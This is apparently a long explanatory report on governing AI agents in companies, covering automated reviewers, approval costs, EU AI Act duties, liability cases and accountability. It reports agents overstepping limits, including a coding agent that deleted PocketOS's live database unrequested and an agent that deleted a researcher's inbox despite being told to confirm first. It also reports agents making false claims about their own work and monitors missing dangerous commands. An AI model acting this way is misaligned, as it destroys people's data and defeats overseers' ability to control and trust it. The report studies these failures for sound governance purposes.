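Before any agent is involved, the company can decide which facts a supplier approval requires. Ordinary software could fill in the price, open lawsuits and latest audit result from the purchasing, legal and quality records, and block the request while any field is blank. The procurement manager would then see the failed audit whether or not the agent mentioned it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes displays that organise an agent's actions around the user's expectations for the task and point out departures from them.

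A supplier might have a problem that nobody thought to include in the form, so the manager needs access to the underlying records and enough time to use them. She could also compare the suppliers for a few randomly chosen purchases before she sees the agent's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a system's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it.

### Automated reviewers

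Some vendors sell guardian agents, AI systems that check other agents' actions and can block an action or pass it to a person. Their main advantage is that they can check all 100,000 actions without fatigue. In Anthropic's test, its automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did as well late in a session as early on.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a way to check an agent's actions automatically. Ordinary software allows actions on a safe list, such as reading a file, and a language model checks most of the rest in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases,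 the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

If those rates held for the company with 500 agents, its reviewer would raise about 400 false alarms a day and catch eight of the ten harmful actions. Employees could review the alarms in about 20 hours, less than half the time the 1% random sample takes. But only 1 alarm in 50 would be real, and people who face a long run of false alarms tend to start approving the flagged actions. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

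A second reviewer adds less than one might expect if it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose each misses a share m of harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. An agent's errors and those of the guardian that watches it can be correlated too. If both run on the same model, the guardian may fail to flag the agent's mistakes for the same reason the agent made them. They may also rely on the same wrong record. A guardian that does well on errors invented by testers could therefore do much worse on its agent's real errors.

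Little direct evidence shows how strong this effect is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether agents' claims about their own work were true, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human reader accepted 36%. The model was lenient towards agents, but they didn't compare judges from different model families, so they couldn't tell whether similarity was the cause.

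A company can reduce the overlap by using another developer's model for the guardian, giving it facts from other systems, and enforcing simple limits with ordinary software. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its reviewer so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those explanations and the results of earlier tool calls, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach.

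Someone also has to choose the guardian's settings. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer, used alone, missed only 6.6% of overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. For the company with 500 agents, that would mean about 8,500 false alarms a day instead of 400, and 0.7 missed harmful actions instead of 1.7. Which setting is better depends on how much harm the company will accept to avoid delay. Customers can also configure which systems Anthropic's reviewer treats as trusted and which exceptions it allows, and one careless exception could undo much of its benefit.

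The guardian can't be held accountable for these choices, so the company should give it a named owner and a registry entry like any other agent. The owner should approve changes to the settings and regularly test the guardian on the agent's past mistakes.

### The case for removing approvals

Approvals that people click through slow work down and can make a company think it has a safeguard when it doesn't. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action will create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In August it made automated review the default for Claude Code on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated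 review. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

A company can estimate whether an approval is worth keeping. It pays for itself if

p × c × L > k

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses, L is the average loss from a harmful action, and k is the cost of one approval. Suppose an employee who costs $36 an hour spends ten seconds on each of the 100,000 daily requests, so k is $0.10. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful and the employee refuses 13.6% of those, approvals pay only when the average loss exceeds about $7,400. In the risk-sorted queue, 8 requests in 1,000 are harmful. If an employee takes three minutes over each and refuses half of the harmful ones, approvals pay when the average loss exceeds $450. Neither would be worthwhile for $80 refunds, even before counting the shopper's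 wait, but both would be for deleting a live database.

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where a user may see dozens of requests a day, and it shows only that frequent approvals work badly. The same users who approved 97% of individual actions rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but they show that people don't automatically agree to everything. Even in Yan's experiment, participants who decided on every action stopped about 60% of the overreach. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages when they supervised an agent, often because they ended the task when something looked wrong. However, they also paid less attention to the rest of the page.

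Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Commenting on the August results, software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approvals don't work. But he points out that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather limit the data and tools that an agent can reach.

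One compromise is to reduce approvals in stages as an agent proves reliable. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes this but doesn't test it, and proving reliability takes many checks when harm is rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 claim in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the retailer would have to check about 30,000 claims in a row without finding one that did. At 200 claims a day that takes 150 days, and a new model would restart the count. The retailer can still drop approvals for ordinary refunds much sooner, because the payment system limits what a wrong refund can cost. No such limit applies to an agent that can change customers' bank details, so the retailer should keep approvals for those changes and show the employee both the old and the new account.

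## What the law requires of companies that deploy agents

The kitchen-equipment retailer can decide which refunds an employee must approve. If it hired staff in the European Union and used an agent to screen applicants, the law would set some of the requirements for human oversight. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's intended use. Most business agents are not in this category, but contract, consumer and data protection law still applies to them.

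### Which agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring agents that rank CVs. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Adding an approval step therefore doesn't change the agent's classification. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that this oversight doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. *Employment* treats a tool that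 only schedules interviews as exempt, since it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't influence who gets the job.

Assessing a person's creditworthiness is also on the list, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. If the retailer let shoppers pay in instalments and an agent decided who qualified, that agent would probably be high-risk. The fraud agent that scores refund claims would not be, because it doesn't assess anyone's credit.

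The refund agent matches none of the uses listed in Annex III. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as Arthur Cox reads them, a system whose intended purpose matches none of these uses can't be high-risk under Annex III, however large the possible loss. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was probably outside the list too, even though car-rental firms could no longer see their bookings.

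A new task can change whether an agent is high-risk. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a scheduler that gives the most important shifts to the highest-performing workers. If the refund agent began to assign disputed claims to employees based on their past resolution rates, it would probably become high-risk. An AI tool that scored the retailer's employees alongside its agents might also be high-risk.

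### When the duties begin

The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2026, a hiring agent is therefore not yet subject to the high-risk duties. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard had been published and the rest were still under development. The amendment did not change the articles on logs, human oversight and deployers' duties, so companies can already prepare for them.

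A system in use before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore put a hiring agent into service in November 2027 and avoid the duties at first. But few agents stay the same for long, and a new model could count as a significant change if it altered how the agent ranks applicants.

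Some lighter duties already apply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendment did not delay the transparency rule for AI that deals directly with people. The provider must design such a system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The retailer wrote its own email agent, so it must make sure EU shoppers know the agent is AI. It may also have to mark the agent's text in a machine-readable way, a duty that reached older systems on 2 December 2026. Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amendment makes clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level.

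### Logs, oversight and the deployer's duties

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. It doesn't specify whether a hiring agent's log must include prompts, tool inputs or the model version. A log without the model version would arguably fail to meet the requirement, because it wouldn't show that the model had changed.

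Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same duty. A platform that deletes traces after 30 days would not meet this duty, and keeping only a random tenth of traces would be hard to reconcile with it. Neither article mentions protection against alteration, so a log that satisfies them could still be weaker than an audit trail.

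The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it "in a safe state". Much of this resembles the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. If someone stops a hiring agent after 120 of 300 applications, a safe state would have to mean that the other 180 applicants don't count as rejected.

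A well-designed stop button helps the provider comply with Article 14, but the deployer has its own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a company that deploys a hiring agent must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
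- monitor the agent, and if it may present a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first
- keep the logs under its control
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them, and tell applicants that it plays a part in decisions about them

Under Article 27, a bank must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it uses an agent to evaluate creditworthiness. A private employer generally doesn't have to do this for a hiring agent. Companies that breach their duties as deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

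The retailer would be both provider and deployer if it built its hiring agent on Bedrock for its own use. It could also become a provider by turning a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool. In that case, the amendment requires the original supplier to help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises suppliers not to promote high-risk uses in their marketing or contracts unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. Platform vendors therefore have reason to exclude hiring in their terms. If the retailer overlooked such an exclusion, it would take on the provider's duties without a right to the vendor's help.

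### Singapore's framework and NIST's drafts

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers AI agents whatever their purpose. The Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it on 22 January 2026. It updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents from third parties.

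Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes a framework with four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. Limiting risks includes choosing suitable tasks and giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. To make people accountable, a company should divide responsibilities among its managers, product and security teams and outside suppliers, require a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions at set checkpoints, and check that these approvals still work. The technical controls cover testing before launch, gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards.

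Most of the AI Act does not apply to the refund agent, but Singapore's voluntary framework covers it. The framework recommends measures like the agent's $100 limit, its named owner and the approval for changes to bank details. Article 26 of the AI Act has no comparable rule about limiting an agent's permissions. But no regulator can fine the retailer for ignoring a voluntary framework, so it is probably most useful to companies that already want to manage their agents well.

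In the United States, NIST was still gathering views in early 2026. In January it asked for information about securing AI agents, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. As part of the same effort, the concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents, with comments due by 2 April. NIST had also proposed separate sets of security controls for single agents and for systems of several agents. These documents contain questions and plans, so they impose no obligations on companies. Finished standards could matter more, because the retailer could write them into its contracts and a court might treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

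### Air Canada's chatbot and the law that already applies

The best-known ruling on a business's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction afterwards and was refused.

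In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the page the chatbot linked to, and that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read the second argument as implying that the chatbot "is a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

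The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave answers, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here. The tribunal's reasoning still seems to apply if the retailer's email agent promises a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow. Moffatt proved the conversation with a screenshot. A retailer that doesn't keep traces might have to accept a customer's screenshot as the only record of what its agent wrote.

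Other laws lead to similar results. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a shopper can't sue it or recover money from it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

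Two rulings in *Mobley v. Workday* suggest that an employer and its software vendor may both have to answer for the same rejected job application. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs with different employers. Workday argued that anti-discrimination law didn't cover it because it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. In May 2025 she allowed the case to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

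New EU product liability rules will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence. They don't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's, or the loss of data used only for professional purposes. A company in PocketOS's position would therefore have to rely on its contracts or on negligence law.

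### What privacy and accounting rules mean for traces

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any trace that contains an EU shopper's address or an applicant's CV. The retailer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for keeping this data, must not collect more than that purpose requires, and must delete the data when it is no longer needed. It also needs a contract with any vendor that stores traces on its behalf. A shopper can ask for a copy of her data or for its deletion, but the retailer can refuse to delete records that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month retention rule therefore does not allow the retailer to keep everything indefinitely. To help satisfy both laws, a company can store the structure of a trace for longer than its content.

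The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. This restriction already applies to hiring agents in December 2026, a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties do. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent's ranking of job candidates could well be one too if the recruiter almost always follows it. Refusing an $80 refund is less likely to have a significant enough effect. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, and a log of tool calls probably would not be either.

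Accounting rules can require much longer retention. German companies, for example, generally have to keep records that support their bookkeeping entries for eight years. The retailer would need records of both coffee grinder payments long after it had deleted the shopper's photograph. If the reason for a refund exists only in the trace, the retailer should copy that reason into the payment record before deleting the trace.

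Financial firms face stricter rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep many business communications for three years and some other records for six. Brokers that store these records electronically must either use storage that nobody can rewrite or keep a complete audit trail of every change. An agent's emails to a client about a trade may fall under this rule. In the EU, the AI Act lets financial institutions keep a high-risk system's logs with the records that financial law already requires.

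### What a control plane can supply

The table compares the two agents, assuming that the retailer sells and hires in the EU.

| Rules | Refund agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, December 2026 | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; support staff's AI literacy | The same, if it communicates with applicants |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties | Logs, oversight, monitoring, suspension, incident reports, notice and explanations |
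| GDPR | Limits on personal data in traces | The same, plus limits on fully automated decisions |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Limits, named responsibility, checkpoints, monitoring | The same, with a checkpoint before rejections |
| NIST's early 2026 documents | No duties | No duties |
| Contract, consumer and discrimination law | Liability for misleading promises | Liability for unlawful discrimination |

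Article 86 of the AI Act requires the explanations in the second row. A person seriously affected by a decision has the right to ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

A product such as Agent 365 or Dataiku Agent Management can help with almost every duty for the hiring agent, but it usually supplies only part of what the law requires.

| Duty | What a control plane can supply | What the company has to add |
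|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Traces from connected platforms, stored for a set period | A check that every platform's records are complete |
| Oversee the agent | Dashboards and alerts | Trained people with the authority and time to act |
| Suspend it | A stop button on some platforms | The decision to stop, and another way to assess applicants |
| Report serious incidents | The time and details of an event | A judgement that the event is legally serious, and the report itself |
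| Inform workers and applicants | A list of the agents concerned | The notice |
| Explain a decision | The inputs, scores and steps | Reasons that an applicant can understand and contest |

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends documenting a named reviewer, the decisions they may take, what triggers an intervention, whom they can escalate to, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A registry can store all of this, but it can't give the reviewer the authority to intervene. If the head of recruitment has to ask the sales director before pausing the hiring agent, the company probably doesn't meet Article 26.

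### One system or several?

The AI Act sets duties for "an AI system", and lawyers and companies disagree about how well this fits a chain of agents from several vendors. Suppose the retailer's email agent on Bedrock collects CVs, an agent on Databricks scores them, and an agent on Agentforce invites the top ten applicants to interviews. The last agent looks like the Commission's exempt scheduling tool. If each agent counted separately, the retailer might keep most of its hiring process outside the high-risk rules.

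The draft guidelines close this gap. Wilson Sonsini reports that they treat several systems as one for classification when the systems' outputs feed into a single decision. Enzai concludes in its commentary on the guidelines that a workflow split across agents keeps a single legal status, and that companies have to assess it from end to end. On this point the Act works well for chains of agents, because classification depends on the chain's purpose.

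It is less clear who has to do what within the chain. If the retailer combined the three agents itself, it is probably the provider of the combined system. The amended Article 25 requires the provider to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or component, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. Both the provider and the supplier can now be fined for breaching this duty. The requirement seems workable for a fixed chain with five suppliers, but it doesn't work if an agent chooses another company's agent while running, because nobody could have signed an agreement in advance. The retailer can restrict its hiring agents to an approved list of partners, but it then loses some of the flexibility that agents offer.

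Logs are harder still, because each company has to keep only those under its control. All three vendors could comply and still leave nobody able to trace one application from the inbox to the rejection. Article 12 arguably requires more, since it requires traceability for the whole system and the combination is one system. The draft guidelines cover classification and don't settle this question. The amended Act calls for separate guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which could settle it. Until then, a company that builds such a chain would be wise to include a shared trace identifier and the right to export logs in its contracts.

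None of this applies to the double refund, because a refund chain isn't high-risk whether it counts as one system or three. A shopper can complain to the retailer, which sold her the grinder and chose the agents. Whether the retailer can recover its $80 from Salesforce, Databricks or Amazon depends mostly on its contracts with them.

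## From monitoring to accountability

The law makes the kitchen-equipment retailer responsible to its shoppers, but mostly leaves the retailer to work out who is responsible for the $80 refund it paid twice. A control plane can help by supplying a list of agents, a trace of the refund and the name of an owner, but these records don't yet make anyone accountable.

### What accountability adds to a record

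In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor or a journalist, and it doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish a public agency, but their findings can lead parliament to put pressure on the minister.

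Some scholars think explanation and debate are enough for accountability, but Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only volunteering information. He wrote about European public bodies, but his definition works equally well for a company. It also helps to distinguish accountability from several ideas that product descriptions tend to confuse with it.

| Idea | Question | In the double refund |
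|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Can someone reconstruct what happened? | One trace links both payments to one claim |
| Transparency | Can others see the information? | The retailer publishes how often it pays twice |
| Responsibility | Whose job was it to prevent this? | Perhaps the developers who set the email agent's time limit |
| Liability | Who has to bear the loss? | The retailer, unless a contract shifts it to a vendor |
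| Accountability | Who has to explain it, to whom, and with what consequences? | A manager explains it to the audit committee, which can suspend the agent |

A company can have any of the first four without accountability. The retailer could publish every trace without anyone reading them, which is why Bovens doesn't count transparency as accountability. It could also write off the $80 without asking anyone to explain it. A $100 refund limit is a form of control because it directs the agent in advance, but it doesn't require an explanation from anyone.

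The AI agent itself can't be the actor. When PocketOS's founder asked the agent that had deleted the company's database for an explanation, its answer included the line "I violated every principle I was given". This is weak evidence about the cause of the deletion, because a language model can produce a fluent confession whatever the cause was. SecurityBuzz's *When Agents Decide to "Fix" It* nevertheless takes it as a sign that the agent was aware of breaking its rules. A forum also can't fine the agent, and a company that replaces the agent still has to explain why it had access to the database.

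### The argument behind the dashboard

Vendors rarely spell out how monitoring leads to accountability, but their products suggest an argument like this:

1. The system records every action an agent takes.
2. The record shows what caused the outcome.
3. Every agent has a named owner.
4. Therefore, someone is accountable for the outcome.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. They provide an actor and some information, but no forum. The argument also needs these premises:

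- The owner could have prevented the outcome.
- Someone independent of the owner can demand the record and question her about it.
- Consequences can follow.

Traces can be incomplete because of sampling or unconnected platforms, but even a full record of an agent's actions can miss its influence on people. Amazon said that in one March 2026 incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool's log might show only that it answered a question, while the website's change log would show a change made by an engineer. The connection would be visible only if someone recorded that the engineer had relied on the tool.

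AI agents often have no clear owner. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that most organisations can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm, though this is their judgement, not a survey result. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 85% of companies intended to deploy agents but only 21% had mature policies for governing them.

Even a complete set of owners can leave a gap. The retailer's email, fraud and refund agents might have three owners, each able to show that her agent did what she had approved. Nobody owns the refund process as a whole, including the time limit that led one agent to send the claim again. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

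- Hold the organisation to account. This suits the shopper, who doesn't need to know which team made the mistake.
- Hold the person at the top to account, who then questions the managers below.
- Hold any member to account for the whole. Bovens considers this unfair except in small bodies that decide together.
- Hold each person to account for their own contribution. This is the fairest, but it takes the most investigation.

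The retailer could combine them by answering to shoppers as a company and naming one manager for the refund process. That manager would answer to the board and find out what each team contributed.

### PocketOS: known events, disputed blame

Everyone involved at PocketOS agreed within days on the main events of the deletion, but that did little to settle who was to blame.

| Party | Case for blaming it | Reply |
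|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | It left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and its newest usable backup was three months old | Its founder says nothing warned him what the token could do |
| Cursor, the coding-tool vendor | It advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and they didn't stop this one | The deletion was inside a general-purpose web request, which is harder to recognise |
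| Anthropic, the model developer | Its model took a drastic step that nobody had requested | It controlled neither the token nor the database |
| Railway, the cloud host | Its interface deleted live data without confirmation or delay | The request carried a valid token, though Railway and PocketOS disagree about whether customers could limit such tokens |

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Cursor and Railway, including the way Railway stored backups, and left the model's part for a later post. Executives at security companies quoted by SecurityBuzz put more of the blame on PocketOS for the access it gave the agent. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, argued that the episode showed the need for better guardrails.

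The trace can't settle this, because several parties could each have prevented the whole loss. If a narrower token, a block in Cursor, a more cautious model or a delayed deletion would each have saved the database, then the absence of each was a cause of the whole loss, and causation alone gives no way to divide it into shares. Telukunta and colleagues found that 82% of the documented agent failures they examined involved more than one of four levels, from the single agent to the operation of a whole fleet. They devised the levels themselves, and the percentage depends on that choice, but the PocketOS failure also involved more than one level.

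Dividing the blame requires a rule about who should have done what. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard, so extending the delay to requests from programs was probably cheap and would have protected every customer. PocketOS could probably also have kept a recent copy of its database elsewhere at little cost. The rule could plausibly place the loss on either company, but either answer identifies something a company can fix.

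Some of PocketOS's newer customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the restored database. They had no contract with Anthropic and probably didn't know which coding tool PocketOS used, so it makes sense for PocketOS to answer to them first and then pursue its suppliers. SecurityBuzz similarly concludes that responsibility usually rests with the deployer, though suppliers share it.

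### Amazon's outages of March 2026

At PocketOS the parties agreed on the events. At Amazon, outsiders couldn't even establish what part AI had played.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says this led to 120,000 lost orders and that Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. On 5 March, Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage after someone deployed a change without using the formal documentation and approval process.

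| Question | Internal documents, as the press reported them | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| How was AI involved? | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor in a trend of incidents | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| What went wrong? | Safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not fully established | A "user error" by an engineering team, which Amazon's systems allowed to spread too far |
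| Did approval rules change? | Junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

The wording about AI-assisted changes comes from a briefing note described in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether that person was correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment. Amazon says the Financial Times later corrected some of its claims.

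Some of the conflict may come from different definitions. The note described a trend over several months, while Amazon's statement covers the incidents that one meeting reviewed. An "AI-assisted change" can also include one that an engineer wrote by hand after asking an AI tool for advice. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary extra checks on about 335 critical systems. If these checks covered all changes, Amazon could tighten approvals without a special rule for AI. But its statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own account of an engineer who followed an AI tool's bad advice.

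Amazon also told The Register that it stood by its earlier statement that it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". That could be true even if AI led to more outages. Suppose 1 change in 100,000 causes an outage, with or without AI. If AI tools let engineers make two million changes a year instead of one million, outages rise from 10 to 20 while the rate stays the same. To test the statement, an outsider would need the number of changes and incidents with and without AI, and Amazon controls those records.

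Amazon held people to account internally. A senior vice-president called engineers to a meeting to examine the outages, and stricter checks followed. Journalists outside the company could ask questions but had to rely on leaked documents. Amazon sells AI coding tools as well as using them, so it has a commercial reason to play down their part in an outage. Its account may still be true, but this motive is a good reason for someone outside the company to check it.

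Without such a check, disputed claims spread. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* states as fact that Amazon added senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, without mentioning that Amazon denies it. It bases its advice to executives partly on that claim.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

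One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument showed them the water level directly, and the tank they used to infer it was misleading. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks. Early headlines still blamed human error.

Product certification rules can build this outcome in. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research shows that people handle sudden handovers badly. If the plane then crashes, only the pilot can be at fault under the rules. A company could easily repeat this with agents. If its monitoring product only has to send the owner an alert, the product has worked once the alert goes out, and any failure after that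 is the owner's.

Amazon's phrase "user error" partly fits this pattern, as does its earlier claim that a "misconfigured role" caused an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. But Amazon also admitted that its systems let the March error spread, and the reports name no engineer who took the blame. People can also blame themselves. ICAEW recounts how an AI safety researcher at Meta told an agent to confirm before acting, and it started deleting her inbox anyway. She called this a "rookie mistake" on her part. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

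The retailer's head of customer service could become a moral crumple zone. The registry lists her as the refund agent's owner, but she didn't set the email agent's time limit, can't change the payment system and may need an administrator to stop her own agent. After a costly error, anyone can find her name in the registry within seconds, while finding out who set the time limit might take a week. A manager under pressure to explain the loss may well blame her without investigating further.

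Elish's cases show that this can happen but not how often, because she chose them to illustrate the idea and looked mainly at public blame, not court decisions. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses and blame fell on the manufacturer instead of the technicians. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had worked for months before the story became public. So owners are probably most at risk of blame right after a well-publicised failure, especially if a dashboard showed a warning they could have noticed.

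A manager who will have to answer for an agent has a strong reason to demand control over it. She may insist on a working stop button, a lower refund limit or a test before launch. Nobody has this incentive if the company doesn't name owners for its agents. Bovens similarly notes that public officials often change their policies because they expect a forum to judge them.

The incentive works only if the owner can get what she asks for. Most of the executives in IBM's survey were already accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control, so accountability alone had evidently not given them full control. An owner without control can still protect herself, for example by collecting paperwork or keeping quiet about small errors, but neither makes the agent safer.

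The retailer could make the incentive work by letting her refuse. Before launch, she would test each control she needs and sign a page listing them all. If the finance director won't pay for a control, the page records that, and the finance director answers for failures the control would have prevented. When the agent's job or permissions change, she signs again.

### Independent audits and certificates

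In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Elish, the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US government investigator with access to the technical records, reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The report changed the public account of the crash but not who faced punishment. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

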